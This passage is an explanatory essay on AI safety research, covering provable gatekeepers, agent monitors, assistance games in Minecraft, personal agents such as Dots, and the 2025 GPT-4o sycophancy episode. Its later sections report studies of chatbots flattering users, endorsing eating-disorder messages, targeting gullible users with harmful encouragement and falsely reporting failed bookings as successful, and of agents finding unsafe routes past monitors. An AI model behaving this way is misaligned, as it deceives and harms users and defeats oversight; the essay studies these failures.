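None of these theorems prevents engineers from building systems that are easy to prove safe. Rice's theorem applies to programs written in C, yet the seL4 team proved a C program correct. They needed a proof for the program they had written, not a method that works for every C program.

Pérez-Acle expresses what a gatekeeper needs as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where P is the set of safe programs, O is the set the gatekeeper must accept to be useful, and A is the set it actually accepts. The theorem rules out A = P, but P may be much larger than O, so a gatekeeper could reject many safe programs and still be useful. Linux already uses such a gatekeeper for eBPF extensions, small programs that run inside the kernel. It rejects any extension it cannot prove safe, and programmers learn to write code that it accepts.

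How often a cautious checker can reach a verdict depends on the rule. When Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, his checkers could prove whether the program obeyed or broke the rule against the forbidden action in 98.2% of cases. For the rule about keeping a secret, they reached a verdict on only 42.6% of the programs whose behaviour he could determine. Checkers may do worse on larger programs. In a separate experiment with small finite models, a crude safety rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

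Refusals can be a bigger problem for an AI agent, which has to finish whole tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models. In one study of agents that carried out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes.

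A monitor that blocks 94% of unsafe actions can easily miss one over repeated attempts. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts and the monitor catches each independently with probability 0.94, the chance that it catches them all is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. Even if the monitor blocks every unsafe action, the agent may still fail to do what the user asked.

The result comes from a single study whose monitor relied on rules of thumb, so it doesn't measure how much performance would suffer if the monitor demanded proofs. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty. Their main search ended in May 2026, and newer agents may recover better when a monitor blocks them. But with any gatekeeper, keeping each step safe doesn't guarantee that the task gets finished safely. For example, a home robot that refuses to cook any meal it cannot prove harmless will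 avoid cooking something harmful, but it will also fail to make dinner.

The survey also found that writing the requirement was a bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25–34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### Answers that come with a proof

A user can check each answer instead of certifying the whole model. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was correct.

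The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. The proof is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The checker only has to confirm the equation and that 6 divides both numbers. No pair of whole numbers would make it accept a wrong answer.

More generally, the checker may question the model over several rounds, a process called an interactive proof. The checker is sound if, for every question and every wrong answer, no model, however capable, can make it accept that answer with probability greater than some small s. How often a model proves its answers is an average that depends on the questions people ask.

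| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the last row, a user who accepts only proved answers rejects 2.6% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. Those are few rejections, but the task suits the method unusually well. Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each task. A person also has to write each checker and know exactly what counts as correct, and nobody has written such a checker for whether someone's sister would like a particular present.

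*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends interactive proofs to tasks that depend on human judgement. Its example is a long legal contract, written by an AI, that would be expensive to have a person read in full. The AI has to prove that it combined many individual judgements correctly, and a person checks only a few of those judgements. The method works if a small fraction of wrong judgements would not change the overall verdict.

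Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages and the AI has misjudged more than 1% of them. A person who checks 300 at random will find a mistake about 95% of the time. But if only one passage is wrong, the chance of finding it is 3%, and one bad clause can ruin a contract. Random checks would probably also miss a single disastrous action among a robot's thousands of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method of this kind can work for all computations.

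People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a checker that performs every step exactly. An owner who approves a robot's plans while making breakfast can't be relied on to do that.

### Cryptography as a precedent

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that wants to make guarantees of this kind the basis of AI safety. Two of its founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers. Goldwasser won the Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs. The third founder, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute. They take modern cryptography as their model. People once designed ciphers by trial and error and patched them after they were broken. Cryptographers then defined security precisely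 and invented methods that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions.

The analogy holds in an important respect, because cryptographers designed particular ciphers without needing a test that sorts every possible cipher into secure and insecure. They proved that breaking their ciphers would require solving a problem they believed was too hard. Theorems about arbitrary programs likewise don't prevent someone from designing a particular AI system and proving it safe in the same way. Cryptographers also plan for opponents cleverer than themselves, as anyone trying to control a superintelligent machine would have to.

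But cryptographic proofs depend on those problems being hard. RESI writes that cryptography's main inventions have withstood decades of attack. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption used online. Engineers can replace a weak cipher and keep the definition of security, but they might not get the chance to replace a failed assumption behind a superintelligent machine's safety.

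Another concern is whether RESI's approach is fast enough. RESI answers "It has to be", and hopes that AI tools will speed up the research. It has not yet settled its working groups' topics. Like Russell, its founders also expect commercial incentives to help, because a company that can offer stronger assurance without making its product less useful faces less risk when it releases a model.

The biggest difference from cryptography is what the proofs are about. Almost everyone who sends a private message wants only the recipient to be able to read it, so cryptographers could define secrecy once for all users. An assistant's users want different things and often cannot say exactly what they want.

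## An assistant that works out its user's goal in Minecraft

Even when people can't say exactly what they want, an assistant may be able to work it out from what they do. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. Their assistant helps a person build a house without being told what it should look like. They trained the assistant by solving an assistance game, the model that Russell, a co-author, wants to use instead of fixed objectives. This game has around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most earlier assistance games had about ten.

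### The game in symbols

An assistance game has two players, a person (H) and an assistant (R, for robot), and the following parts:

- S is the set of states. In Minecraft, a state records the block at every location, where the players are and what they are carrying.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and the assistant. At each step, both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing.
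- Θ is the set of possible goals. The person knows which goal θ is the real one, and the assistant doesn't.
- P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the players' actions turn state s into state s′.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which both players share.
- p(s₁, θ) gives the initial probabilities of starting states and goals.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less later rewards count.

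The players try to maximize the expected total reward, E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ at the second, and so on. The off-switch game is a related but much smaller game, with a single decision.

The person's behaviour is described by π(a | s, θ), the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is θ. The assistant's belief b(θ) is the probability of each goal given everything it has observed. When the person acts, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

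b′(θ) = b(θ) × π(a | s, θ) / (the sum of the same product over all goals)

In the game, d(s, θ) is the number of blocks the players would have to place or break to reach the goal. The reward for each step is the reduction in this number, d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ), so a correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but the intended signs are clear from its text. If a block is correct with probability p, the expected reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive for that step alone only if p is above 1/2.

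### What one block reveals

Suppose the person wants either a tower or a wall, and the assistant's program gives each a probability of 0.5. The assistant can place ten blocks, which are worth +10 if it guesses the right structure and −10 if it guesses wrong and nobody removes them. It can also ask the person, which always gets the right answer but subtracts 3 from the total because it interrupts them.

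At the start, building has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 and asking has a value of 10 − 3 = 7, so the assistant should ask.

Now suppose that before it does, the person puts one block on top of another. Someone building a tower would do this with probability 0.9, and someone building a wall with probability 0.1. The probability of a tower becomes:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

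Building the tower is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, while asking is still worth 7. The assistant now does better to build than to ask, even though the person hasn't said anything.

The assistant could also have planned to wait for that first block. If the person's only other choice was to put the block beside the first one, either choice would have raised the probability of one structure to 0.9. Waiting would then have been worth 8 minus the penalty for the delay, making it better than asking as long as the penalty was less than 1. The Minecraft assistant always has to learn by watching the person, because the game has no action for asking a question.

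These results depend on π, the model of the person. If people who want walls actually stack their second block 60% of the time, the probability that the person wants a tower is only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Building is then worth 2, and the assistant should have asked.

### Planning without the blueprint

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. No computer could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability that each type of block belongs at each location. These 11,000 probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing any single block, because the reward counts blocks one location at a time.

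They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. PPO could easily build a house when it had the blueprint, but without one, the assistant it trained contributed 0.0% of the house. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant tried was wrong, so it mostly learned to build nothing. The reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to tell whether the assistant had helped.

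Several adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, raised its contribution to 7.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and can recognise a win. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which result would count as a success, so AssistanceZero has to predict both:

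1. The network takes in the history of the game so far and predicts which block belongs at each location.
2. It also predicts the person's next action.
3. A search program tries out sequences of actions in simulation. It uses the predicted actions to work out the next state and the predicted blocks to estimate the reward. The network also suggests which actions to try and estimates how well the rest of the game will go, so the search doesn't have to simulate every sequence to the end.
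4. The assistant acts on the result of the search, the person acts too, and the network makes new predictions.
5. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network. Its predictions move towards the real houses and the person's real actions, its suggestions towards the choices the search made, and its estimates towards the rewards that followed. Then the process starts again.

The fifth step requires the training program to have the blueprint of every practice house. The assistant never sees the blueprint during a game, but someone must have written it down. This is easy for houses, since Minecraft players have built thousands of them, but nobody has a comparable collection of complete and correct descriptions of what families want from a home robot.

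### Simulating the person

Training takes far more games than volunteers could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated person. To create this simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games. The builders could see the goal, which was shown as a transparent outline over the game. They worked alone in half the games, and in the other half they had help from an experienced player who couldn't see the outline.

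The researchers compared eight simulated people. Some maximised the reward, some imitated the recordings, and some combined imitation with planning. The following table shows one of each, working alone:

| Builder | Error in predicting real people's actions | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
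| Imitates and plans | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The builder that maximised reward was much too fast and predicted people badly. This supports Russell's concession that machines need a realistic model of how people think, because an assistant trained with a perfect planner would misread ordinary hesitation. The imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated and it fell far behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the builder that both imitates and plans.

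All the simulated people in the Minecraft experiment knew exactly what they wanted, which makes the problem easier than it is in most homes. Somebody designing a real house may well decide on a porch halfway through, and the experiment doesn't test what the assistant would do then. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied simulated people who are still finding out what they like, with 100,000 runs for each kind of person. Assistants with the right model of the learner helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. But an assistant that treated a learner as someone with settled tastes who occasionally slips could leave that person worse off than with no assistant.

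### Results with simulated and real people

The final comparison tested AssistanceZero against two other assistants on houses they had not seen in training. The first was a network trained to predict what a builder would do next, the way code-completion tools predict the next line. The second was the same network, trained further to imitate the experienced human helper. This further training is called supervised fine-tuning, and it is the first stage of the usual method for training chatbots.

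| Assistant | House completed | Actions the simulated person took | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took 27% fewer actions and finished slightly more of the house. In an earlier test with a different simulated person, the assistant did equally well when it chose actions directly from its network, without searching during play, so its advantage over PPO came from the training.

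The real volunteers each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero's rating was about 60% of the way from the imitating assistant's to the expert's.

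This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a problem too large to solve exactly. It is weaker evidence that they beat the methods companies use. The imitating assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers chose. The researchers also did not compare AssistanceZero with the later stage of chatbot training, in which people rate the model's answers. That would have required someone to judge individual actions, most of which are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

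The experiment also doesn't make the assistant provably beneficial. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot always picks the option with the highest expected value. AssistanceZero only approximates that choice, and the evidence that it helps comes from tests.

### What it does when someone corrects it

Volunteers were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

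Bayes' rule explains why this is the right response, even though nobody programmed a rule for it. Suppose the assistant has built eight columns four blocks high, and it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person wanting that height and 0.3 to the person wanting a height of three. The person then breaks the top block of one column. Someone who wanted three blocks would do this next with probability 0.5, and someone who wanted four would do it by accident with probability 0.02. The probability that the person wants three rises to 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02), or about 0.91. Removing each of the other seven top blocks now has an expected reward of about 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82.

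The network has learned from the practice houses that the walls of a house are usually the same height, so one correction can settle seven other decisions. The same inference would be wrong for a castle with battlements, and the person would have to put the blocks back.

The correction also works without further training. The network's connections stay the same, and only its estimate of this house changes. A company that wanted its next assistant to build lower walls from the start would have to collect such corrections and train on them.

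### Learning what someone wants while helping them

A more common way to use human feedback has two stages. Developers first learn a reward function from people's behaviour or ratings, then train a machine to maximise it. During the second stage the learned function is a fixed objective, as in Russell's standard model. If a person then objects to what the machine does, their objection won't change the function unless the developers start again.

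In an assistance game, the assistant learns and acts in a single stage. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that this gives the assistant better reasons to learn. As *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) puts their point, such an assistant can reduce its uncertainty where its decisions require it. For example, the Minecraft assistant can start digging the foundation as soon as the person has outlined it. It doesn't need to know the shape of the roof yet, and the person will probably reveal it by starting to build the roof. A two-stage assistant would have to learn about the roof, the windows and the door before digging anything.

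Someone's reaction to half-finished work is also evidence of what they want, but a two-stage assistant can't learn from it because its learning stage ends before it starts working. Companies partly make up for this by collecting feedback after release and training new versions. But that process is slow and averages over many users, while the person in the Minecraft game had the walls corrected within the same game.

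The drawback is that the assistant has to plan for every goal it considers possible and for what it might learn later. Shah and colleagues showed that when the person's behaviour follows a fixed pattern, this is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, a known type of problem in which one agent makes decisions without seeing part of the state, in this case the person's goal. Researchers can therefore use existing methods, though problems of this size are usually impossible to solve exactly. Real people also don't follow a fixed pattern. For example, they might leave all the digging to the assistant once they notice it digs well.

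Some researchers prefer not to guess at rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do serious harm. It instead proposes an assistant that tries to increase its user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens. Such an assistant might clear rubble from a building site and bring materials within reach. This is safer when the assistant has no idea what its user wants, but less useful when the user's wishes are obvious, as when someone wants a cup of coffee and the assistant only gives them more ways to make it.

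### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to train a language model with an assistance game. Messages would replace blocks, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. A language model playing the user would know the description, and the assistant would have to work it out from the conversation. At the end, another language model would judge from the description whether the assistant had completed the task.

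The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because the judge would score it on the whole conversation. Training on people's ratings usually scores a single reply, which favours a confident guess over a question. The assistant would also have less reason to deceive its user, because the judge would still give it a low score if it convinced the simulated user that a broken program worked. For coding, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, so the assistant would score higher by finding bugs the user had missed.

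The plan moves the difficulty to the simulated user and the judge. A language model playing a customer may be more patient and articulate than a real one, and an assistant trained with it could learn to expect answers that people don't give. The judge can also make mistakes, and a capable assistant may learn to exploit them. It would then be rewarded for fooling the judge, just as an assistant trained on user ratings is rewarded for fooling the user. The approach should work best where the judge can check the result directly, as in coding, and worst for tasks like advising someone about a quarrel.

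Theoretical work has continued with *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), which cites AssistanceZero alongside research on online prediction and on how agents develop a shared language. Like the off-switch theorem, a proof of optimality applies to real users only if they behave as the game assumes.

### Dots and Muse

Companies now sell personal agents that act through their users' accounts, much as Russell expected. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December extended them to those paying $20. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for an instruction, depending on which accounts its user connects. Meta's popular Muse is a direct rival.

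OpenAI advertises Dots in terms close to Russell's. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that Dots learn what matters to their users and find ways to help before anyone asks. In one example, a Dot notices that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Users can decide in advance how much a Dot may do alone. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for when ChatGPT may read a connected account or act through it. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can also write Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a Dot acts. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature need the user's approval.

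The Dot also needs the user's approval to log in to a website, but only once. After that, it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). This spares the user repeated requests, but approving a login gives little information about what the user would want the Dot to do on the site.

How much an approval reveals depends on how carefully the user reviews requests. Suppose a Dot estimates an 80% chance that its user wants the refund request sent. If she is a careful user who approves 98% of the requests she wants and 10% of those she doesn't, her approval raises the estimate to 0.784/(0.784 + 0.02), or about 98%. If she approves everything without reading it, the estimate should stay at 80%. An agent that mistook her for a careful user would become more confident with each approval and have less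 and less reason to ask.

A refusal is often more informative but harder to interpret. The user may have returned the TV already, or may think the request looks like a scam. Corrections are better evidence because they show what the user wanted instead. If she rewrites the Dot's draft to sound less demanding, the Dot can use that tone in the next refund request and probably in her other emails.

An agent can remember this feedback for one user, or the company can train future models on it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe how a Dot that texts its user draws on the same memory as in the app. If users leave memory on, eligible information from their connected Google apps may also help personalise ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*. Xcelcor advises users to check the setting that controls whether a Dot's work trains OpenAI's models.

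*How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Meta's AI tools, along with ChatGPT, among those that collect conversations to improve their responses. This general description doesn't establish whether Meta trains on what Muse's users approve, refuse or correct.

Sam Altman told Ortiz that the limited first release would help OpenAI learn how people use Dots, and the company said it had worked with early subscribers to make Dots more reliable. This is at least partly the commercial pressure Russell predicted. OpenAI measures success partly with an evaluation called LifeVal, which covers tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. An agent could do well on these tasks and still be bad at judging whether its user wanted them done.

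Neither Dots nor Muse is known to use an assistance game. A request for approval doesn't show that an agent uses one, because a program with a fixed rule to ask before every purchase would make the same request without estimating anything about its user. The fixed rule may be the better design for purchases, because the agent keeps asking no matter how often its user approves.

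## The ChatGPT update that learned to flatter

Approvals and corrections take users some effort, so companies also collect quicker feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings ChatGPT users can give an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI used those ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them instead of what was true or useful. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

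Russell had counted on plentiful evidence of what people value. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users to learn from, but it said that giving their ratings more influence had probably made ChatGPT worse.

### Released on Friday, withdrawn on Monday

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbots. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

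The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

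Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI later called its decision to trust the users over the testers "the wrong call". The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

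The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. If users give more thumbs-ups to flattery, training on those ratings produces a flattering model, which then does well in a test that counts them. The testers' unease was the only evidence without this bias.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its second account, OpenAI also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release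 even when the metrics looked good.

Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the flattery. But there is a mathematical reason to expect such a signal to cause problems.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences in two stages. First, people choose between two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict those choices. Then they train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

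The usual formula for fitting the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how maximising these scores affects a bias in the comparisons. If training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

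For example, a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold. The chatbot can agree or correct them, and at first it agrees 30% of the time. The people comparing answers choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, which is a modest bias. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405β), which is 1.5^β:

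| Strength of training, β | Probability that the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

People chose the correction two times in five, but a strongly trained chatbot almost never gives one. The reward model recorded their preferences accurately. Maximising its score causes the distortion by turning a slight majority into a nearly fixed rule.

Some developers skip this training and have the chatbot write N answers, then show the user the one with the highest score. In the antibiotics example, the user then gets a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With N = 10, the chatbot agrees with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The size of the bias makes no difference, so the probability would still be 97% if people had chosen agreement only 51% of the time and the reward model had learned this exactly.

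People's dislike of obvious flattery doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose one in ten of the agreeing answers is so gushing that people choose it over a correction only 1% of the time. The average score for agreement then falls slightly below the score for correction. But with β = 1, training still raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 37%, because it nearly eliminates the gushing answers and makes the smoother agreeing answers more common.

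A company that combines several signals can also go from reducing sycophancy to amplifying it without noticing. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 higher than correction. If the weights are 80% and 20%, correction is ahead by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If they are 60% and 40%, agreement is ahead by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and training amplifies sycophancy. These invented figures can't establish what happened to GPT-4o, but they fit OpenAI's statement that its main signal lost influence.

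Shapira and colleagues also checked how common the bias is. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a chatbot pick its highest-scoring answer from a growing number of attempts, it became more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. So training on these scores would often make a chatbot more honest, but it would make it more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

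Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers consistent with it. They did not test this, but thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the prompts.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.405 cancels the bias and keeps agreement at 30%. This stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that was already there. Developers would also need software that reliably detects agreement with false beliefs, and a chatbot could learn to exploit that software's mistakes. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, there may be no agreed fact to check the answer against.

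### How people respond to agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first gave 11 AI models a large set of personal questions and statements, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The set included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

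They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat their actions as justified, and the other half got one with instructions to treat them as unjustified. Compared with the second group, people who had talked to the sycophantic version:

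- felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right;
- were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship;
- rated the answers' quality about 9% higher;
- were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

In another experiment, which used imaginary conflicts, participants trusted advice less when they were told an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much.

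The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery in one respect, because the other chatbot disapproved of whatever the user had done. Most people would find that unpleasant, so the flattering chatbot's 9% lead is not very large. The experiments show that people's ratings don't reflect a harmful effect on their judgement, but not that people prefer flattery to good advice, because no version of the chatbot was neutral or tactfully honest.

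The models are also old by now. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025). Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy had declined from one generation of its models to the next but had not disappeared.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

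The episode complicates Russell's commercial argument. Some users complained when GPT-4o became too flattering, but others complained when OpenAI took away a model whose manner they liked. A company that wants to keep both groups has no simple reason to prefer honesty. However, the model OpenAI restored was not the April update, and the people who protested may not have been typical users. They also had other reasons to complain, since OpenAI had given little warning before removing a tool they relied on.

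### Conversations that people rate highly and later regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read and classify the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

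They looked for conversations that could disempower people by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm that someone's colleagues were spying on them, declare that a partner was toxic, or write a break-up message that the user sent unchanged. Severe cases were rare. Beliefs were severely distorted in 0.076% of conversations, but that would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot that has 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

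Sharma and colleagues then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases in ordinary use | Thumbs-up rate for moderate or severe cases | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs that the harm had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
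| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

People who had sent messages written by Claude sometimes came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them and kept giving good ratings.

These correlations come only from users who chose to give a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But if people generally noticed and disliked this kind of influence, the ratings should have been lower.

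A bias in the ratings may not fully carry over to the product. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and selected the answers with the highest scores. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so the reward model didn't reproduce the users' apparent preference for them, but it didn't correct the problem either.

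The share of potentially disempowering conversations in the rated sample rose over the year to late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide in a chatbot had changed.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A model that knows something about its users can target particular people instead of flattering everyone equally. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. A thumbs-up doesn't compare two answers, so the researchers used a method that makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this over several rounds, as a company might with successive releases.

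In one setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but the 2% who were gullible or overly dependent gave good ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. It identified these users from cues in their background descriptions, even when those descriptions did not call them gullible.

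This is the best strategy for a model that maximises ratings, since treating both groups alike would lose approval from one of them. It is also hard to detect with an A/B test, because 98% of users seem as satisfied as before and the remaining 2% seem happier. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than the original.

In another setting, which resembled the work of personal agents, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they were told about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

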